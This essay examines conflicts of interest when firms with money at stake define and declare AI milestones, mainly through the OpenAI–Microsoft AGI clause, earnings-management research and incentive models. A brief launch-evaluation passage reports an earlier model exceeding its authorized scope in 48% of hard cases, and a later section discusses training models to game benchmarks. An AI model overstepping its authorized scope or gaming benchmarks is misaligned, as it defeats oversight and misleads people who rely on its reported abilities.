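# Conflicts of interest when parties with money at stake define AI milestones

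## What an AI milestone is and when defining one is a conflict of interest

An AI milestone is a level of AI capability or achievement that people try to define and detect. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of ability of a person. Other milestones are narrower, such as a passing score on a test or enough skill in biology to help someone build a weapon. Contracts, prizes, company safety policies and laws attach money or duties to milestones, and the people who define a milestone or announce the result often gain or lose depending on whether it is judged to have been reached.

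OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had an arrangement of this kind with its investor Microsoft, to which it paid a share of its revenue. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025, the payments would stop once OpenAI declared AGI and an independent expert panel verified it. Before those terms, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration. OpenAI stood to gain from AGI's arrival and was also responsible for announcing it. Under the amended terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April 2026, the payments now run through 2030 regardless of technological progress.

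A trigger is a rule that makes money, rights or duties change hands once a milestone counts as reached. Triggers also exist in law. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) to help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. A stake is what a party gains or loses if the milestone counts as reached, and a party can have one without any trigger. The chip maker Nvidia, for example, has a stake through the demand for chips. Its head, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was his second such declaration that year and that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors.

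### The four powers

Before anyone can say that AI has reached a milestone, someone has to choose the definition, choose the test, produce the evidence and declare the result. One party can control all four steps or only one, and the launch of Astra provides examples of both cases.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI described a new evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI, which also sells the model being tested, held all four powers: it decided what counted as going too far, built the test, ran it and published the result. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went too far in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%.

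For ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation held most of the powers. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation wrote its own definition of AGI, built the games, set a human baseline with about 500 members of the public, ran Astra and declined to call the result AGI. OpenAI's influence came through the evidence. A model takes a test through a harness, the software and settings around it, including tools, memory and number of attempts. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests in a form ARC Prize cannot read.

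ARC Prize refused to declare AGI, but others have done so. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes a similar audit for any definition of AGI, and adds the question of who may revise the definition. Revision is best treated as part of the power to define, because a party that can change the definition after seeing the results controls it, no matter who drafted it.

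### What makes a conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medical ethics. In 1993 Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, defined it as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is the purpose of the job, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is typically money, though *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson 2009) also lists professional advancement, personal recognition and favors to friends. Most secondary interests are legitimate in themselves but become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in the decision.

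For an AI milestone, the primary interest is correctly determining whether a system has reached it, and the secondary interest is the money at stake for whoever defines it.

On this account, a conflict of interest is a situation, and it exists whether or not the stake sways anyone. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* likewise treats finding a conflict as a judgment about the circumstances, not the person. This approach is practical because outsiders can rarely establish why someone decided as they did, and the decision maker may not know either.

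Michael Davis, a philosopher who writes on engineering ethics, emphasizes how conflicts of interest affect the reliability of judgment. His commentary on the case *Taking a Position of Influence* considers an engineering professor whom a university wants on a grants committee, although the professor is applying for one of the grants. The professor may mark rival proposals down without noticing, or may try too hard to be fair and mark them too generously. So a conflict makes a verdict less trustworthy without showing which way it is wrong. Similarly, a board anxious not to look self-serving could delay a declaration of AGI that the evidence supports.

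It is not obvious that any of this applies to companies, because doctors have a duty to their patients, while a firm negotiating a contract is expected to look after itself. If two firms openly argue their own sides over the meaning of AGI before they sign, "conflict of interest" seems the wrong term. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) says that a conflict requires other people to rely on the decision maker's judgment and one of the competing interests to have an ethical claim to come first. These conditions begin to hold when the signed contract gives one firm the job of saying whether AGI has arrived, or when regulators and investors act on what a developer reports. Huang's remarks are a marginal case, since everyone knows what Nvidia sells and no contract is known to depend on Huang's opinion.

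Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. In Thompson's scheme, a conflict is more severe when the secondary interest is larger, the relationship behind it is longer or closer, the decision maker has more discretion, or a bad decision could do more harm. It is less severe if independent reviewers can check the decision.

Several neighboring things are easy to confuse with it:

- Bias is an actual lean in someone's judgment. A researcher who has spent twenty years on language models may overrate them with no money involved, and a party with a large stake may judge perfectly well.
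- Fraud requires intent, as when a developer knowingly reports a false score. Thompson treats a decision that a payment has really distorted as a different and worse offense than a conflict of interest.
- Strategic definition-setting means choosing or changing a definition or test because of its effect on one's stake. It is something a party does, and the conflict of interest is the situation that makes it tempting.
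- In a conflict of obligation, both interests have a fair claim to come first. A regulator that wants early warning of a dangerous capability and also wants to avoid false alarms is in this position, and selling shares would not help.

Honest disagreement is harder to separate from a conflict of interest, because the same person can have both. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, while Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who adopted the term before business leaders did, thinks Astra still lacks a creative spark. The two would probably disagree even if neither had a financial stake in the industry. Agüera y Arcas works for a company that sells AI, which is a reason to want a second opinion but not to think his argument is wrong. Aguilera Briones makes a similar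 point about definitions in general, arguing that an author's profiting from a criterion doesn't make it false but does make it less suitable as a public standard.

### Why AI milestones are unusually open to it

Thompson's remark about discretion applies to AI milestones. A laboratory technician following a fixed procedure has little room to be swayed, and the scientist in charge of the study has much more. Whoever decides whether AI has reached AGI has even more, partly because they also choose what the term means.

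*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Agüera y Arcas instead looks for generality, noting that people can ask a language model for an open-ended range of things and that such models do things nobody directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, expects a truly intelligent system to learn and reason better than people do after reading far less. These three standards lead to different conclusions about Astra.

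| Source of the definition | What a system must do | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agüera y Arcas | Handle an open-ended range of requests | Passes, as did the language models of 2023 |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans, with high autonomy, at most economically valuable work | Unsettled |
| Bach | Learn and reason better than people from much less reading | Fails |

Whether AI has met the charter's definition is unsettled because nobody has measured "most economically valuable work". AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures for Astra on tests of work tasks, including 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Such scores cannot be converted into a share of the economy, and without human scores for comparison, they do not show whether Astra or people do the work better.

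Small changes in wording can also change which systems count as AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) contrasts the charter with a description by Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, in which AI matches human performance at *all* tasks. Matching humans is easier than outperforming them, as the charter requires, but covering all tasks is much harder than covering most. OpenAI's own descriptions have also varied. When Microsoft first invested, OpenAI (2019) described AGI as a system that masters fields to the world-expert level, and more of them than any one human. A brilliant research assistant that acts only when prompted might meet that description but not the charter's requirement of high autonomy. Willison also recounts a press report that the two companies' contract equated AGI with the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit is a poor measure of generality, since search engines earn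 a great deal and nobody calls them AGI.

Aguilera Briones made a more systematic comparison, using published evidence about the systems of 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that they were AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions that count performance on a chosen set of tasks. It failed under a psychometric definition, which requires a system to match the educated adult across the whole range of human cognitive abilities, because the systems had severe gaps, notably in long-term memory. Such models were at the first level, "Emerging", on Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels. The scoring was one person's work and the systems are now old, but better data on the same systems would not have removed the disagreement, because the definitions measured different things.

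Even after the parties fix a definition, they still need a test for it, and tests go out of date within months. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In July GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Astra's comparable score in September was 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 99.9% many outlets compared with GPT-5.6's score came from a different harness. By November GPT-6.2 had scored 100%. ARC Prize had said at the outset that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it is now working out what its next benchmark should measure. Replacing tests this often is reasonable for a research program, but under a contract somebody would have to pick a new test every year or so, already knowing roughly how the current models would do on it.

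The developer also holds most of the evidence. Many of the scores reported for Astra come from OpenAI itself. AGI Society adds that OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, so its developer may know whether a milestone has been reached months before anyone else can check.

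### Hard cases

Suppose a researcher owns no shares in any AI company but has argued for years that AGI is decades away, and now sits on a panel that must decide whether it has arrived. Thompson lists recognition as a secondary interest, so by that standard the researcher has a conflict. Bero and Grundy would disagree. They think a conflict of interest is something a person could in principle get rid of, that it pushes in a consistent direction, and that its influence can spread well beyond one individual, as the influence of industry sponsorship does. A reputation doesn't meet the first two criteria, because a researcher can't give it up and scientists win fame on both sides of most questions. But *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* found that the vast majority of the authors it covered count such non-financial interests as conflicts.

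The panelist is a hard case for both camps because a published forecast shows which way its author leans but can't be sold off. Bero and Grundy would disclose the panelist's record and also seat someone with the opposite record, which still looks like the better remedy. They cite an analysis of experts whom US drug advisory committees excluded over "intellectual conflicts of interest". Every exclusion led to a decision that favored industry, and no committee had excluded anyone for supporting a product. An AGI panel that barred everyone with published views would also lose most of the people who know the subject.

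A sceptic who is paid to doubt is a simpler case. If a company's license lasts until AGI and it pays an expert to say that AGI has not arrived, the expert has a financial conflict, just as a paid enthusiast would. Industry funding shifts published results toward the sponsor's product, even after researchers control for the quality of the methods. That evidence counts against the Scottish judge in *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco* (2005) who, as Bero and Grundy recount, thought the tobacco company's well-paid witnesses less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had given their careers to the research. The expert's role also matters. An open advocate does limited harm because the audience knows to discount the testimony, but the same person would be a serious problem on the panel or writing the test. A writer whose subscribers pay for scepticism has a milder conflict, because no one has bought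 a particular verdict.

The last case is a company that could both gain and lose from a declaration of AGI. After October 2025 Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, worth about $135 billion, and it also received revenue payments that would end at AGI. For each dollar OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would lose about 73 cents (ignoring tax and timing), because it would still own about 27 cents of that dollar through its shares. But if a verified declaration raised OpenAI's value by a tenth, Microsoft's shares would gain about $13.5 billion. Whether Microsoft would gain or lose overall depends on the size of the future payments and on how investors reacted, and the answer could change from one year to the next.

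Opposing financial stakes do not reliably cancel out, and a company may not have to choose between them. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition based on economic value can serve a firm that tells investors AGI is arriving and also a firm that tells regulators it is not here yet, and that the same firm can do both. The firm's interest is clear enough in each conversation, and it can act on both conflicts of interest as long as it is free to use a different definition with each audience.

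## How money at stake can shape a definition

A party that is free to choose a definition may still choose honestly. The case for expecting otherwise, at least on average, has four steps:

1. The definition of the milestone leaves room for choice.
2. The party that chooses gains from one answer.
3. Other people cannot cheaply detect or correct a self-interested choice.
4. So, over many choices, definitions will tend to move toward the answer that pays.

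This can happen without anyone lying, but the argument depends on people responding to the gain, knowingly or not. That is an empirical claim, and the best evidence on it comes from accounting.

### Objections to the argument

Bargaining should limit how freely either party can choose a definition. If a lab profits from a loose definition of AGI, its investor loses money by it and has a strong reason to tighten the wording before signing.

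The theory of incomplete contracts explains why a definition usually leaves some room for judgment. A contract is incomplete when it does not cover every possible situation, so somebody has to decide the cases it leaves out. The economist Oliver Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* calls this power "residual control rights" and treats it as a good like any other, which one owner may hold or several may share. Hart was writing about the ownership of firms, but the right to decide whether a loosely defined AGI has arrived works in much the same way. An investor who lets the lab declare AGI can ask for a larger share of revenue in return, and both may be happy with the deal. The larger share compensates the investor for a self-serving declaration, but it does not make the declaration accurate. Regulators and members of the public who later rely on the declaration had no part in the bargain.

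Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the theory, arguing that parties who can foresee what each outcome would be worth to them can often write a contract as good as a complete one, even if they cannot describe the outcomes in advance. VoxEU calls this argument "devastatingly esoteric" but credits it with turning Hart's later research away from residual control rights. The argument relies on elaborate contracts that commercial agreements rarely resemble.

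Detailed rules still leave room for discretion. Lev (2003), in *Corporate Earnings*, describes an American accounting rule that closely resembles an AI milestone. A software company counts development costs as an expense until the product passes a test of "technological feasibility", then counts later costs as an asset, which raises current profits. IBM and Computer Associates routinely recorded such assets. Microsoft recorded none, which implied that none of its products had ever passed the test. Lev thinks Microsoft used the test's flexibility to understate its profits, perhaps to make itself a less attractive target for antitrust lawsuits.

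A second objection is that reputation also affects what a party gains from its choice of definition. A lab that declared AGI on the strength of a mediocre chatbot would lose credibility with customers and recruits, which deters absurd claims. In closer cases, though, reputation and money can favor the same choice. Executives surveyed in *The economic implications* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) believed that hitting earnings benchmarks builds credibility with the market and supports the share price.

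Courts and auditors sometimes catch manipulation that reputation does not deter, but slowly. The energy company Enron beat analysts' profit forecasts in all but one quarter from the end of 1997 until shortly before it went bankrupt in 2001. Lev noted that more than a year after the collapse, nobody knew its true earnings, or how far its managers had broken the accounting rules rather than merely exploited them. A court faces the same difficulty with a declaration of AGI. It can ask whether the contract permitted the declaration, but a party breaks no rule by choosing the permitted reading that serves its own interests. Lev adds that the incentive to manipulate estimates is stronger because honest errors are hard to tell from deliberate ones.

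The last objection is that people change definitions for good reasons. Many people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play master-level chess, and they dropped the idea when they learned that chess programs didn't have it. But changes made for good reasons can still form a self-serving pattern. Suppose researchers keep finding sound arguments for loosening a definition and equally sound ones for tightening it. A lab that adopts the convenient revisions immediately and delays the others will end up with a convenient definition, even though it can defend every change it made.

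### When declaring pays

A hypothetical lab earns $30 billion a year and pays an investor 20% of that, or $6 billion, until it reaches AGI or the agreement ends in four years. Declaring AGI today would save the lab $24 billion if the declaration stands. If a court overturns it, the lab would still owe all the payments and would lose another $6 billion in damages, legal fees and lost business.

Let *p* be the chance that the declaration stands. Compared with never declaring, the expected gain in billions of dollars is

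24*p* − 6(1 − *p*),

which is positive whenever *p* is above 20%. A lab that expects to lose in court three times out of four would still come out $1.5 billion ahead on average.

More generally, if *S* is the saving from a declaration that stands and *C* is the cost of one that fails, declaring pays when

*p* > *C* / (*S* + *C*).

The saving is the revenue share times yearly revenue times the years left, so an end date affects the decision by limiting the years left. The chance of success the lab needs depends only on the ratio of the cost of a failed declaration to the saving. A failed declaration would have to cost $24 billion for the lab to need an even chance of success, and $216 billion, or about seven years' revenue, for it to need a 90% chance.

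The formula leaves out the option to wait. Suppose the chance of success is 30% today but will be 60% in a year, when a better model is ready. Declaring now is worth $3 billion. Waiting gives up a year's saving, which leaves $18 billion at stake, but the better odds make the later declaration worth $8.4 billion. So even a lab that cares only about money may wait to declare.

Money at stake can also push a party to declare too late. Suppose the investor had the power to declare, with the same $24 billion at stake and the same $6 billion penalty if a court overruled a refusal. If *p* is the chance that a court would find that AGI had arrived, the investor would refuse whenever *p* was below 80%, while a lab with that power would declare whenever *p* was above 20%. Between 20% and 80%, the same system would therefore count as AGI if the lab decided but not if the investor did. A lab may want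 delay too, for instance if reaching AGI would bring new legal duties. On Lev's reading, Microsoft treated the feasibility test as a milestone it preferred not to reach.

Vague wording can itself be valuable to whoever has the power to declare that AGI has arrived, because they can wait to see which answer pays more. Suppose the invented lab signs its contract facing two equally likely futures. In the first, a declaration saves it $24 billion. In the second, the law has attached heavy duties to AGI, and a declaration would leave the lab $10 billion worse off. A precise test that the lab's model passes would trigger the clause in both futures, for an average gain of $7 billion. Under vague wording, the lab would declare AGI only in the first future. If a declaration has an 80% chance of standing, that future is worth $18 billion and the average is $9 billion. The lab should therefore be willing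 to pay up to $2 billion for the vaguer clause.

A vague definition is also easier for the other side to dispute in court. In this example, the lab would do better with the precise test if its declaration had less than a two-thirds chance of being upheld.

### Announcements and targets

Announcements can matter even when no contract depends on them, as when a lab tells investors how capable its new model is. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this kind of situation. A well-informed sender reports to a receiver, whose response affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender reports only which of several broad ranges the truth lies in. The closer their interests, the more informative the report can be.

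In a simple version of the model, capability can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Investors want to value the lab at its true level, while the lab wants a valuation 0.1 higher. Exact reports cannot work, because a lab at 0.5 would say 0.6 and investors would learn to mark every report down. Two broad labels can work if the lab uses "promising" for anything below 0.3 and "AGI" for anything above. Investors then value the lab at the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A lab at exactly 0.3 would like a valuation of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either label. The lab therefore uses "AGI" for 70% of the scale. If it wanted a valuation 0.25 or more above its true level, investors could learn nothing from any set of labels.

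In this model, investors get less detail from the lab, but it does not mislead them on average, because they know its stake and discount what it says. Discounting does not protect anyone when a contract ends payments on a declaration of AGI, because the payments end in full even if everyone doubts the declaration.

Evidence that outsiders can check is a partial safeguard. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach with models in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Similarly, a lab whose test scores anyone can verify cannot invent a score, but it can choose which scores to publish.

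Money can also distort the result while the definition stays the same. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. If a contract pays out at a certain benchmark score, a lab can train its model for that benchmark, and the score will rise faster than the ability it was meant to measure. In accounting, Lev similarly distinguishes manipulation by accounting means from manipulation by real means. WorldCom, a telephone company, used accounting means when it recorded about $7 billion of expenses as assets. A company uses real means when it offers wholesalers unusual discounts to bring next year's sales into this year. Setting a definition strategically resembles manipulation by accounting means. Training for the benchmark resembles manipulation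 by real means, and a tighter definition does not prevent it.

### Evidence from reported earnings

There have been too few declarations of AGI to show whether people respond to a threshold with money attached. Company accounts are much more plentiful and have an obvious threshold at zero, between loss and profit. *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?* (Burgstahler and Chuk, 2015) lists the rewards for reaching it, including better terms from suppliers and lenders and a higher share price. These rewards depend on reaching zero, while the cost of adjusting the accounts rises with the size of the adjustment, so adjusting should be worthwhile only for firms that would otherwise fall slightly short. The same should hold for AI milestones, since a declaration is harder to defend the further a system falls short.

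In the classic study, *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (1997), Burgstahler and Dichev sorted American firms' earnings, adjusted for firm size, into narrow bands. Without manipulation, the number of firms in each band should be close to the average of the bands on either side. Instead they found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits, and the same pattern around zero change in earnings from the previous year. Lanier (2003) reports their estimates that 30–44% of firms that would otherwise have shown a small loss used their discretion to avoid it, as did 8–12% of those facing a small decrease.

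Santana and Sarquis (2021), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, repeated the analysis on 38,388 listed firms in 116 countries from 1996 to 2017. They again found that small profits were far more common than small losses, but they found no consistent sign that firms were avoiding earnings decreases.

The cause of the gap is more controversial. Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, argued that researchers' methods affect the pattern, particularly dividing earnings by share price or market value and using samples that leave out more firms on one side of zero than the other. Burgstahler and Chuk replied that Durtschi and Easton had shown only that other methods make the gap disappear, not that the usual methods create it. Durtschi and Easton's approach gave most of the weight to the smallest firms and used earnings bands of the same dollar width for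 firms of very different sizes. When Burgstahler and Chuk scaled the bands to firm size, they found a significant gap, even in raw dollar earnings, for all but the smallest quarter of firms, where the evidence was inconclusive.

*Why Are Earnings Kinky?* (Dechow, Richardson and Tuna, 2003) examined discretionary accruals, the part of profit that rests on managers' estimates and not on cash received. If managers were inflating those estimates to avoid reporting a loss, firms with small profits should have had higher discretionary accruals than firms with small losses, but both groups had high ones. The measure may have been too crude, or firms may have turned losses into profits in other ways. Employees may also have worked harder because they had a clear goal, in which case some of the firms just above zero had really earned their profits. Similarly, a lab that pushes to reach a milestone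 before a deadline may really reach it.

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on auditing and financial reporting. *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared* (Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson, 2015) found that the shortage of firms reporting small losses vanished soon afterwards and did not return. But *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity* (Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier, 2022) found that, when firms with sales under $2 million were excluded, the decline was gradual and began in the 1990s, which makes it hard to credit the Act. The dotcom boom had added many firms to the databases that had almost no revenue and very high market values. Their losses were small relative to those values, so they filled the gap just below zero without anyone's behavior having changed.

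They suggest the gap may also have shrunk because the New York Stock Exchange relaxed a listing rule. Until 1995, profits were an important condition for staying listed. If the rule change explains the decline, it fits the incentive account, because firms had less to gain from showing a profit. But the old rule could also have created a gap by keeping loss-making firms out of the data.

There is still little consensus on how to interpret the evidence, according to Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025) in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*. They repeat the accounting scholar Ray Ball's complaint that academics claim to detect distortions that well-informed auditors apparently miss. Their own estimates are nonetheless consistent with manipulation. Among firms with slightly higher profits but no sales growth, the pattern matched a mix of about 65% accounting adjustments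 and 35% real changes in operations.

Incentives probably explain a good part of the gap. Burgstahler and Chuk cite studies that found gaps in earnings measures that carry a reward, but none in closely related measures that have the same statistical quirks and little or no reward. The estimate of 30–44% deserves less confidence because Chardonnens and colleagues found that the surplus of small profits was generally smaller than the shortage of small losses, so not all the missing losses became small profits.

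### Signs of strategic redefinition

The earnings studies can show that some firms in a group manipulate their earnings, without identifying which firms do. With AI milestones, people usually need to judge a single case, and four features of a redefinition help them do so.

The timing of a change to a definition is the easiest thing to check. A change made after the results are in, or shortly before a payment falls due, deserves more suspicion than one announced beforehand. ARC Prize had warned in advance against treating even a perfect score as AGI, so it was not changing its standard when it declined to call Astra's 99.9% score AGI.

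A change also deserves more scrutiny when it favours whoever made it, especially if it runs against other evidence. In early 2002 the telecoms equipment maker Lucent set aside $192 million for customers who might not pay, down from $705 million in the same quarter a year before, although the outlook for its customers had worsened. The smaller figure raised its profits. Lucent replied that it reviewed these accounts regularly, and Lev uses the case to show how hard manipulation is to prove. One convenient revision is weak evidence of manipulation, because an honest one will suit the reviser about half the time. If each revision were like a coin toss, five in a row would suit the reviser by luck only once in 32 times. Revisions to AI tests often aren't like coin tosses, because the tests tend to get harder as models improve, whoever writes them. Comparing a change with what others in the same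 position did therefore helps. Lev compares the returns that three financial firms expected on their pension funds in 2001. Merrill Lynch assumed 6.6%, while Bank of New York assumed 10.5%, which made its reported profits look better even though its fund lost almost 32% that year.

A party discloses a change of definition by publishing the old and new wording together, with its reasons and its financial stake in the outcome. Quietly replacing a sentence on a website is a bad sign, and so is giving investors one definition and regulators another. Disclosure alone proves little, because a party that changed a definition for money can still give a respectable reason.

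Rescoring old results under the new definition is the most informative check. Suppose a lab adopts a new definition in June and declares that its June model is AGI. If last year's model also meets the new definition, either AGI arrived a year ago or the new definition is too easy. If the June model also meets the old definition, the change made no difference to the result. Lev proposed a similar check for company accounts, in which firms would regularly revise past earnings as facts replaced their estimates. The revisions would expose managers who had skewed the estimates. Rescoring an AI model is harder when its developer has withdrawn it, because outsiders can no longer run it.

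## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft is the best available case for judging how money affects a definition of AGI. As Microsoft's stake grew from a $1 billion investment to a holding worth about $135 billion, the two companies changed the terms for what counts as AGI and who decides. They relied first on the definition in OpenAI's charter (2019), then on a profit test (2023), then on an expert panel (October 2025), and then on fixed dates that made AGI irrelevant to the payments (April 2026).

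### 2019: the charter's definition

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling its technology. OpenAI needed the money for computing power. It explained in the announcement, which Willison quotes, that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus. Instead, it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, under a deal that excluded AGI.

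The contract became public only in May 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

This is almost exactly the wording of the charter, which OpenAI published in April 2018, fifteen months before the deal, so OpenAI is unlikely to have written the definition to suit the contract. But a phrase that works in a mission statement can be too loose for a contract. Willison remarks that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs something more concrete.

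The two texts also differ slightly in that the charter refers to "systems" and the contract to "a system". The charter's wording might allow a company to add together the abilities of one model that writes software better than people do and another that does better legal work, whereas the contract apparently requires a single system to have all the necessary abilities.

A system could also meet the definition and later stop meeting it because it lowered the price of the work it does. Suppose desk work accounts for $60 of every $100 of work and physical work for the other $40. A highly autonomous system that outperforms people at all desk work and no physical work would meet the definition, because it covers 60% of the total. If sales of the system then halved the price of desk work, desk work would be worth $30 against $40 for physical work, or about 43% of the total, and the system would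 no longer qualify. Valuing all work at the prices of one fixed year would solve the problem, but the definition doesn't specify a year.

The definition also doesn't specify who decides whether a system meets it. In a 2023 description of its structure, OpenAI assigned that decision to the board of its nonprofit parent and confirmed that Microsoft's licenses did not cover AGI. It also said that most of the directors were independent and held no equity in OpenAI. This reduced the conflict of interest, because those directors would not personally profit from declaring that AGI had been reached, although the organization they ran would still have gained.

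It is less clear what Microsoft would have lost. Willison says the clause would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" suggests a narrower loss, with Microsoft keeping whatever it had already licensed but getting nothing newer. The practical difference might have been small after a few years, because AI models go out of date quickly.

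As written, this version favored OpenAI, which raised money without selling the rights to what it considered the most valuable thing it would ever make. Microsoft may not have minded much. OpenAI's best language model in 2019 was GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph, so giving up rights to AGI probably seemed a small concession.

### 2023: a profit test

By 2023 OpenAI had released ChatGPT and Microsoft was investing far more, so Microsoft appeared to have more to lose from the concession. WIRED reported in 2025 that the companies had added a second test in 2023, called "sufficient AGI". The first test was still a declaration by OpenAI's board that the company had reached AGI. To pass the second, OpenAI also had to show that its technology could generate a set level of profit, and Microsoft had to agree but could not unreasonably refuse.

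The profit threshold for AGI was about $100 billion. The Information, a technology news site, found the figure in documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, and Willison quotes the report. The companies took the figure from the maximum total profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit.

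OpenAI needed a system capable of earning the $100 billion in profit, even if it had not yet earned it, so whether a system passed would depend on a forecast. Suppose a system makes $10 billion of profit in its first year. If profits stay flat, it takes ten years to reach $100 billion. If they grow by 50% a year, it gets there during the fifth year. Over a three-year period, the system would fail in both cases, since even the faster growth yields only $47.5 billion. The reported test gives no time limit, so OpenAI could have argued for a long one and Microsoft for a short one.

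Profits also depend on more than the technology. If two companies built equally capable systems in the same month, competition might push prices so low that neither could earn $100 billion, and so neither would have "sufficient AGI". A company with a mediocre system might still reach that figure if it had no rivals.

Microsoft gained the most from the change, because OpenAI could no longer satisfy the whole clause on its own. But a right to refuse on reasonable grounds is much weaker than a veto. Microsoft could hardly have cited the billions it would lose by agreeing as a reasonable ground. It would have had to dispute OpenAI's forecasts, and a court could have judged whether its objections were reasonable.

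WIRED also reported that the contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI itself. The companies' later announcement supports this, since OpenAI listed among the October 2025 changes that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI". While the bar lasted, a loose definition of AGI would have brought the end of Microsoft's license closer and might also have put more of its own research off limits.

The profit test is a clear case of strategic definition-setting, since the companies chose it for its effect on their stakes. Both knew what they were agreeing to, so neither deceived the other. But members of the public who read OpenAI's charter would have thought AGI meant outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and would not have known about a second definition based on profit until The Information reported it in December 2024.

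### The "Five Levels" paper

According to WIRED, OpenAI held back an internal paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which proposed a scale for classifying AI systems by what they can do. WIRED's sources thought the paper's specific claims could have complicated a later declaration of AGI. OpenAI replied that the five levels were an early attempt to classify stages and terminology, and that the document was not a scientific research paper.

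Such a paper might have caused trouble for OpenAI. If it had reserved its fourth level for systems that make discoveries unaided, and OpenAI had later declared AGI based on a third-level system, Microsoft's lawyers could have quoted OpenAI's own researchers against it. A published scale could also have helped OpenAI by giving it a standard to cite once a model had reached a high level, but it would have committed OpenAI to one standard before anyone knew which standard would suit the company.

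This is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest than the profit test. The sources were anonymous, and companies shelve papers for many reasons, including poor quality. Bloomberg had also reported the outline of the scale in July 2024, so the basic idea was not secret. Still, a paper under OpenAI's name would have been more useful to Microsoft in a dispute than a news story.

### October 2025: an expert panel

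In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's cooperation to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI wanted the change so that it could raise more capital. Fortune reported that the negotiations with Microsoft lasted nearly a year and were the main obstacle to the plan.

Under the agreement the companies announced on October 28, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The panel could reject a declaration it considered premature. Under the published terms, it had no power to act if OpenAI declared too late or not at all.

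The agreement also split Microsoft's rights into several parts, and AGI would end only some of them.

| Right or payment | When it would end |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | When the panel verified AGI |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers | At AGI |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first |
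| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products | At the end of 2032 |

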